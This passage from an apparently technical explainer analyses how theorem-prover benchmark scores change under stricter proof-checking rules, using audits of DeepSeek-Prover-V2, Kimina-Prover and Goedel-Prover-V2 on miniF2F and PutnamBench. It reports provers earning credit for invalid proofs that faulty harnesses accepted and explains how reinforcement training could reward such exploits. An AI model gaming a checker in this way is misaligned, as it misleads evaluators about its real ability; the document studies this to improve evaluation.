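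By default, Lean-eval publishes a proof two months after accepting it, but participants with a private repository can choose to keep their proofs private. Lean-eval keeps an encrypted copy in both cases, so it can recheck a withheld proof if someone finds another kernel bug. The delay gives participants temporary privacy, but it does not keep published proofs out of the training data of later models.

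## How scores and rankings change under a different rule

Anyone can measure the effect of an acceptance rule by rechecking accepted proofs under a second rule. The few groups that have done so found that a stricter rule can leave one prover's score unchanged while removing a large share of another's. Such uneven losses can reverse a ranking and make it harder to tell how much of a reported gain comes from the prover.

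### Two ways to split a gain

When an earlier paper tests prover *M*₁ under rule *R*₁ and a later one tests *M*₂ under *R*₂, one way to split the reported gain is to compare the provers under the new rule and measure the rule's effect on the old prover. It is equally valid to compare the provers under the old rule and measure the rule's effect on the new prover:

S(*M*₂, *R*₂) − S(*M*₁, *R*₁) = [S(*M*₂, *R*₁) − S(*M*₁, *R*₁)] + [S(*M*₂, *R*₂) − S(*M*₂, *R*₁)]

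The total is the same, but the parts differ unless the new rule affects both provers equally. The audit of published miniF2F proofs by Yang and colleagues gives a real example. These are the numbers of test problems solved, out of 244, under their two rules:

| | Compiled code permitted | Strict rule | Effect of the strict rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimina-Prover | 197 | 186 | −11 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | 217 | 217 | 0 |
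| DeepSeek's lead | 20 | 31 | +11 |

If one paper reported Kimina-Prover's score of 197 under the permissive rule and a later paper reported DeepSeek's 217 under the strict rule, the reported gain would be 20 problems. Comparing both provers under the strict rule attributes 31 problems to the better prover and −11 to the change of rule. Comparing them under the permissive rule attributes all 20 to the prover and none to the rule. Both attributions are correct, because DeepSeek's lead is larger when no prover may rely on the compiler.

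Papers usually report only two of the four scores: the old prover's under the old rule and the new prover's under the new rule. With a third score, a reader can calculate one of the splits. With the fourth, the reader can calculate the other and see whether the two differ. Averaging the two splits would attribute 25.5 problems to the prover, but it would hide the most useful fact in the table, that the rule affects only Kimina-Prover.

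If one prover leads another by *d* problems, and a stricter rule removes *a* solutions from the leader and *b* from the other, their order reverses when *a* − *b* is greater than *d*. A rule that removes the same number of solutions from both does not change their order, even if that number is large.

### The ProofGate audit

ProofGate, the software that Yang and colleagues built for their audit, looks for three kinds of problem that can inflate a pass rate. A proof may be incomplete or rely on unwanted axioms, a formal statement may not match the original problem, or a statement may be vacuous, meaning that its hypotheses contradict each other, so anything follows from them. ProofGate traces axioms, searches for banned tactics, looks for counterexamples and estimates how well each formal statement matches its English version. It combines the results into one score, called Faithful-Pass.

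Yang and colleagues traced the axioms of 635 proofs, 438 of them by DeepSeek-Prover-V2, and ran each collection with the version of Mathlib its developers had used. This avoided failures like the 73 that RexWang counted when he replayed DeepSeek's proofs in a newer Lean. No proof contained `sorry` or an axiom the prover had added, so Kimina-Prover's eleven `native_decide` proofs were the only ones to fail the strict rule.

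DeepSeek's perfect result is for a collection that its developers had already corrected by withdrawing the one `apply?` proof among the original 439. The audit confirms that the correction was complete, but it does not show that DeepSeek's harness never accepted an invalid proof. The collection also contains only one successful proof per problem, so it provides little evidence of how often the harness made mistakes during the whole run.

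Nobody can use the proof files released for Goedel-Prover-V2 to recheck its miniF2F score under another rule. Its developers labelled the files as miniF2F proofs, but Yang and colleagues found that they contain the benchmark's statements, each still ending in `sorry`. The abstract of *Goedel-Prover-V2* announces the release of models, code and data, so outsiders can generate new proofs with the same model, but checking those would test a new run rather than the one behind the published score.

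The estimate of how well statements match their originals, which uses SBERT, a model that compares the meanings of two texts, was less reassuring. It flagged 15.2% of the DeepSeek test items as misaligned, within 1.2 percentage points of the rate that experts had found in ReForm, an earlier project. But the software and the experts may have flagged different problems, so the estimate is better for selecting statements for review than for correcting scores.

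### Kimina-Prover and DeepSeek's direct mode

DeepSeek's best configuration leads Kimina-Prover by more under the strict rule, so their order does not change. The order is less certain for DeepSeek's direct mode, which writes a proof without first reasoning in ordinary language. The table lists the audited results and the scores that Ren and colleagues reported for up to 8,192 attempts per problem.

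| Prover | Published score | Published proofs under the strict rule |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, large model with reasoning | 217 (88.9%) | 217 (88.9%) |
| DeepSeek, small model with reasoning | 200 (82.0%) | Not audited |
| Kimina-Prover, 72 billion parameters | 197 (80.7%) | 186 (76.2%) |
| DeepSeek, large model in direct mode | 191 (78.3%) | Not audited |
| DeepSeek, small model in direct mode | 183 (75.0%) | Not audited |

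Kimina-Prover leads the large DeepSeek model's direct mode by six problems in the published scores. If the strict rule removes all eleven of Kimina-Prover's `native_decide` proofs and none of DeepSeek's proofs, Kimina-Prover falls five problems behind. That loss of eleven would be larger than the seven problems Kimina-Prover gained when it went from 1,024 attempts, where its published score was 77.9% (190 problems), to 8,192.

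This reversal depends on two untested assumptions. The first is that DeepSeek's direct mode would lose few or no proofs. Yang and colleagues audited the 438 proofs that DeepSeek released and found none that uses compiled code. Those proofs probably came from the reasoning mode, since the 217 in the test half match that mode's score. The direct mode uses the same model, so it probably uses compiled code rarely too, although a different prompt can change which tactics a model chooses.

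The other assumption, that Kimina-Prover would have found no other proof for any of the eleven problems, is harder to defend. Kimina-Prover had thousands of attempts at each problem, and some may have produced an acceptable proof that its developers had no reason to publish. GasStationManager's agent also replaced `native_decide` in every Kimina proof he tried, although it used a different model and could revise its work.

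DeepSeek's direct mode comes out ahead only if *b* + *r* is less than 5, where *b* is the number of solutions it would lose and *r* is the number of Kimina-Prover's eleven problems for which Kimina-Prover would find another proof. If Kimina-Prover found new proofs for five of the eleven, DeepSeek's direct mode could at best tie.

Other differences between the two evaluations matter less here. Ren and colleagues used the version of miniF2F that Kimina-Prover's developers had released and revised one more problem in the test half, which cannot account for a gap of five or six problems. However, they copied Kimina-Prover's score from its developers' paper, so the two provers also ran in different harnesses. Neither the published scores nor the audited proofs settle which prover is better.

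### An audit that halved the gain from search

Vamshi and Yang provide stronger evidence because they ran the provers themselves and checked every proof that compiled, not just one per problem. They wanted to know whether a tree search could solve more problems than plain sampling, in which the model writes each complete proof independently.

In each round of the search, a language model proposes four possible next steps of a proof in plain English, and the prover writes complete Lean proofs that follow each one. The search scores each step using a language model's rating of it and the share of its proofs that compile, then uses these scores to choose which part of the plan to develop in the next round. Four rounds of four steps make 32 attempts with two proofs per step, or 128 with eight.

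After the runs, Vamshi and Yang added `#print axioms` to every compiled proof and removed those that depended on `sorryAx`. For the small DeepSeek-Prover-V2 model, this greatly reduced the number of PutnamBench problems solved, out of 659:

| Attempts per problem | Method | Before the audit | Removed | After the audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | Plain sampling | 13 | 4 | 9 |
| 32 | Tree search | 27 | 11 | 16 |
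| 128 | Plain sampling | 18 | 8 | 10 |
| 128 | Tree search | 44 | 19 | 25 |

Before the audit, search appeared to add 14 solutions with 32 attempts and 26 with 128. After the audit, it added 7 and 15, which is 50% and 42% fewer. Search still helped, and the ratio between the methods at 128 attempts hardly changed, from 2.4 to 2.5, so reporting only this ratio would have hidden the drop in solutions added.

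The audit did not change the counts for Goedel-Prover-V2's 8-billion-parameter model. Search added 8 with 32 attempts (from 18 to 26) and 14 with 128 (from 22 to 36). DeepSeek's model had seemed to benefit from search almost twice as much as Goedel's, but after the audit the two benefited about equally.

The ranking of the two provers also changed:

| Tree search | DeepSeek before the audit | DeepSeek after the audit | Goedel, before and after |
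|---|---|---|---|
| 32 attempts | 27 | 16 | 26 |
| 128 attempts | 44 | 25 | 36 |

With 128 attempts, DeepSeek's model went from eight problems ahead to eleven behind. Unlike in the Kimina example, both provers had the same harness, budget and audit. The change came from invalid proofs rather than a disagreement about whether to trust a compiler.

The counts have no error bars. Vamshi and Yang generally averaged their results over five random seeds, and at one point they say they did so for all results. But in the caption of their PutnamBench results, they describe a single run over all 659 problems, which fits the whole-number counts. Another run could therefore change the one-problem difference between 27 and 26, but it is much less likely to close the gaps of ten and eleven problems that remain after the audit.

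### Whether the Lean 4.9.0 fault was responsible

Vamshi and Yang attribute the invalid proofs to the `apply?` fault that affected DeepSeek's original evaluation in Lean 4.9.0 and conclude that the fault persists in Lean 4.15.0, but their own results suggest a different cause.

Rute noted in his summary that, with the original fault, `#print axioms` could not list `sorryAx` because the theorem was missing from the environment. In Vamshi and Yang's audit, the command found the theorem and listed `sorryAx` along with the three standard axioms.

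| | Original fault | Proofs in the later audit |
|---|---|---|
| Lean version | 4.12.0 or earlier | 4.15.0 |
| Theorem in the environment | No | Yes |
| Result of `#print axioms` | Unknown constant | A list that includes `sorryAx` |
| Open universe level | Required | None apparent in the printed example |

The printed example is a proof of problem B5 from the 1997 Putnam Competition, which is about the remainders of towers of powers of 2. The model sets up a proof by induction and tries several tactics on the difficult step. It wraps each one in `try`, which lets Lean continue if the tactic fails, and puts `apply?` last. The proof uses only natural numbers, without the conversions to cardinal numbers that helped trigger the original fault.

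An ordinary unsuccessful `apply?` is enough to explain this example. Kim Morrison's autograder test in Zhu's thread showed that Lean 4.15.0 then adds the theorem to the environment with a `sorry` warning.

The more likely cause is therefore that the harness did not act on Lean's warning. Vamshi and Yang describe their original check as a scan for the word `sorry` in the source text, which misses `apply?`. They ran the proofs through the Kimina Lean Server, which in an earlier test had correctly marked one of DeepSeek's invalid proofs as valid only with `sorry`. It is unclear why the harness did not use this information to reject the proofs here.

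It is also unclear why the problem appeared only on PutnamBench. DeepSeek's model sometimes used `apply?` or the related cardinal-number lemmas on miniF2F and two physics benchmarks, but none of those attempts both compiled and depended on `sorryAx`. Vamshi and Yang suggest that the model did not know enough about the physics problems to write the rest of the proof. This may be true, but it does not explain the result on miniF2F, where the model solves most problems.

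The corrected scores are the same whatever the cause, because a proof that depends on `sorryAx` is unfinished in any version of Lean. But the remedy depends on the cause, since a harness that relies on a text search needs an axiom check even after an upgrade.

### Whether the search caused the invalid proofs

Tree search produced more invalid solutions than plain sampling. However, DeepSeek's model also produced invalid proofs without tree search, and Goedel's model produced none with it. Vamshi and Yang conclude that tree search did not introduce a new trick, although it could increase the number of successful invalid proofs from a model that already uses one.

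The shares of solutions removed support their caution. With 32 attempts, the audit removed 31% of the solutions from plain sampling and 41% of those from search. With 128 attempts, the shares were nearly equal, at 44% for plain sampling and 43% for search. Search produced more accepted proofs, both valid and invalid.

Search could still contribute in a way that these counts cannot isolate. It rewards each proposed step according to the share of its proofs that the harness accepts. With 32 attempts, each step has only two proofs, so one false acceptance adds 0.5 to a reward whose maximum is 2. The search is then more likely to continue from that step, and the next proofs may use the same trick. This effect has little time to grow in four rounds but would have more in a longer search.

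Vamshi and Yang applied their axiom check after the search finished, so their corrected counts still reflect the effect of any effort the search spent on misleading steps. One way to measure this effect would be to run the search twice from the same model, once with the original reward and once with a reward that counts only proofs with permitted axioms.

### Filtering, searching and training under a strict rule

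An audit after the fact is narrower than a new evaluation because it only filters proofs that a prover has already written, without letting the prover adapt to the stricter rule.

The difference depends partly on which proofs the researchers kept. Plain sampling does not use the checker's results to generate proofs, so the attempts would have been the same under either rule. Vamshi and Yang checked every compiled proof and did not stop a run at the first success, so their corrected counts of 9 and 10 are the exact scores of those attempts under the strict rule. Kimina-Prover's 186 is a lower bound on its strict score, because its developers published one proof per problem and another attempt might have passed.

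If a harness stops as soon as it accepts a proof, a false acceptance prevents the prover from looking for a valid one. Removing the invalid proof later leaves the problem counted as unsolved, even though the prover might have solved it with its remaining attempts. The filtered score therefore underestimates what the prover can do.

Search programs and agents use the checker's verdict to choose what to try next. Under a strict rule, an agent whose `native_decide` proof was rejected could try another tactic, and a search would stop rewarding steps that lead to unfinished proofs. Rechecking the old proofs therefore would not give the new score, which could be higher or lower than the filtered one.

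Training under the strict rule can change the model itself. Ren and colleagues used Group Relative Policy Optimization, which compares several proofs of the same theorem and reinforces those that earn more than the others. DeepSeek generated 32 proofs per theorem. If 31 attempts fail and one invalid proof is accepted, that proof earns 1 while the group averages about 0.03. The method therefore strongly reinforces invalid proofs on exactly the problems where the model has no real solution.

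A false acceptance may also affect which problems enter training. Ren and colleagues selected difficult problems that an earlier version of the model could solve. If their harness had wrongly accepted that version's proof of an impossible problem, the problem could have entered training, where only invalid proofs would have earned a reward on it. There is no direct evidence that this happened, but an audit of the final scores cannot undo the effects of a faulty checker on training. Ammanamanchi and colleagues therefore recommend the strictest possible verification in both the training reward and the evaluation.

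Training under a ban on `native_decide` might also teach a model to find proofs that the kernel can check. Kimina-Prover's eleven failures come from proofs it submitted when the tactic was acceptable, so they do not establish whether a version trained without it would do better or worse on these problems.

Vamshi and Yang cite one case in which researchers reported new runs of the same model under different software versions. According to their summary of a measurement by Gu and colleagues, who developed ProofOptimizer, the 32-billion-parameter version of Goedel-Prover-V2 had these scores:

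| Benchmark | Mathlib for Lean 4.9 | Mathlib for Lean 4.19 |
|---|---|---|
| miniF2F, 64 attempts | 90% | 80% |
| PutnamBench, 184 attempts | 86 problems | 75 problems |

The drop on miniF2F is about 24 problems, whereas the smaller DeepSeek and Kimina models' scores differed by less than one problem when Vamshi and Yang ran them in Lean 4.15.0. A prover that writes new proofs can evidently still lose many points after an upgrade. Vamshi and Yang attribute the whole difference to the software version. However, *Goedel-Prover-V2* reports the same result of 86 problems with 184 attempts, so the older scores may have come from the developers' own run. If they did, differences in prompts or harnesses could account for part of the drop.

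Even at its lower score, Goedel's model solves 75 PutnamBench problems, compared with 47 in DeepSeek's corrected record, and it uses fewer attempts. Its lead on miniF2F is much less secure. Its older score of 90% is just above the 88.9% of DeepSeek's large model, and its newer score is well below it. But comparing the newer score with DeepSeek's would repeat the original mistake, because DeepSeek's model ran in Lean 4.9.0 and might also lose points in Lean 4.19.

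### False acceptance over repeated attempts

Even a checker that rarely makes a mistake can produce many false solutions when a prover makes thousands of attempts. Consider a problem for which the prover never writes a valid proof. Let *q* be the probability that the checker wrongly accepts any one attempt, and assume that this probability is the same each time and that the attempts are independent. The probability that the checker correctly rejects one attempt is 1 − *q*. The probability that it rejects all *k* attempts is (1 − *q*)^*k*, so the probability of at least one false acceptance is

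1 − (1 − *q*)^*k*.

When *kq* is small, this is roughly *kq*, so doubling the number of attempts nearly doubles the risk. The table gives the probability that the problem wrongly counts as solved.

| False acceptances per attempt | 32 attempts | 128 attempts | 1,024 attempts | 8,192 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.03% | 0.13% | 1.0% | 7.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.32% | 1.3% | 9.7% | 55.9% |
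| 1 in 1,000 | 3.2% | 12.0% | 64.1% | 99.97% |

Suppose two equally good provers each face 100 problems that they cannot solve, and the checker wrongly accepts one attempt in 10,000. A prover with 32 attempts per problem would average about 0.3 false solutions, while one with 8,192 would average about 56 and so appear far better.

Random false rejections tend to affect scores less as the number of attempts grows, whereas false acceptances accumulate. If a prover writes a valid proof in 1% of its attempts and the checker wrongly rejects a fifth of those proofs, the prover's chance of solving the problem in 32 attempts falls from 27.5% to 22.7%. With 1,024 attempts, the chance is more than 99.9% either way.

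The assumption of equal and independent probabilities does not fit the PutnamBench audit well. With plain sampling, Vamshi and Yang found four falsely solved problems at 32 attempts per problem. If the other unsolved problems had been equally vulnerable, 128 attempts should have produced about 16, but Vamshi and Yang found eight. For tree search, the same calculation predicts about 43 false solutions at 128 attempts, but the actual number was 19. This second calculation is cruder because tree-search attempts influence each other.

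A natural explanation is that the trick works often on a small group of problems and rarely or never on the rest. Once the model has exploited most of that group, more attempts add fewer false solutions. The formula still shows how the risk grows for one problem, but it can greatly overestimate the total for a whole benchmark when the error rate varies between problems.

In plain sampling, most of the apparent gain from extra attempts nevertheless came from false solutions. Going from 32 to 128 attempts raised the count by five before the audit and by one after it. In tree search, the audit reduced the increase from 17 to nine.

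DeepSeek's original results show a similar pattern. Ren and colleagues reported that the small model in direct mode solved 11 PutnamBench problems with 32 attempts, 15 with 128 and 23 with 1,024. When the same model reasoned first, its count rose only from 9 to 10 to 11. If false acceptances were accumulating, we would expect a steep increase like the one in direct mode. The increase alone is not proof of this, since a model can also find more valid proofs with more attempts, and DeepSeek did not release the proofs behind most of the increase.

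### The effect of repairing statements

For comparison, scores can also change when the formal statements change but the checker and prover stay the same. After Ammanamanchi and colleagues manually corrected 20 unprovable statements from four datasets, the small DeepSeek-Prover-V2 model went from no solutions to three, and an 8-billion-parameter version of Kimina-Prover went from none to two.

The original problems also accidentally tested the harness, because any accepted proof of an unprovable statement would have been a false acceptance. The harness accepted no such proofs, which is reassuring but weak evidence. A harness that wrongly credited a prover with 14% of such problems would still have a one-in-twenty chance of making no false acceptances in a test with 20 problems.

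The gains of 10 and 15 percentage points apply only to problems chosen because they were defective. In the same audit, the full version of miniF2F with the most machine-certified defects had 13 among its 488 problems. If all 13 were unprovable and a prover solved 15% of them after repair, it would solve about two more problems. The automatic checks miss many defects in what a statement means, so repairing every faulty statement could have a larger effect.

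Repairs can also lower a score when the original statement was too easy. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found that pass rates fell on ProofNet#, a corrected version of ProofNet, because the corrections restored conditions and requirements that the original statements had left out. One benchmark can contain both types of error, and their effects on the score can partly cancel out, so the total may barely change after a repair even if the set of solved problems changes.
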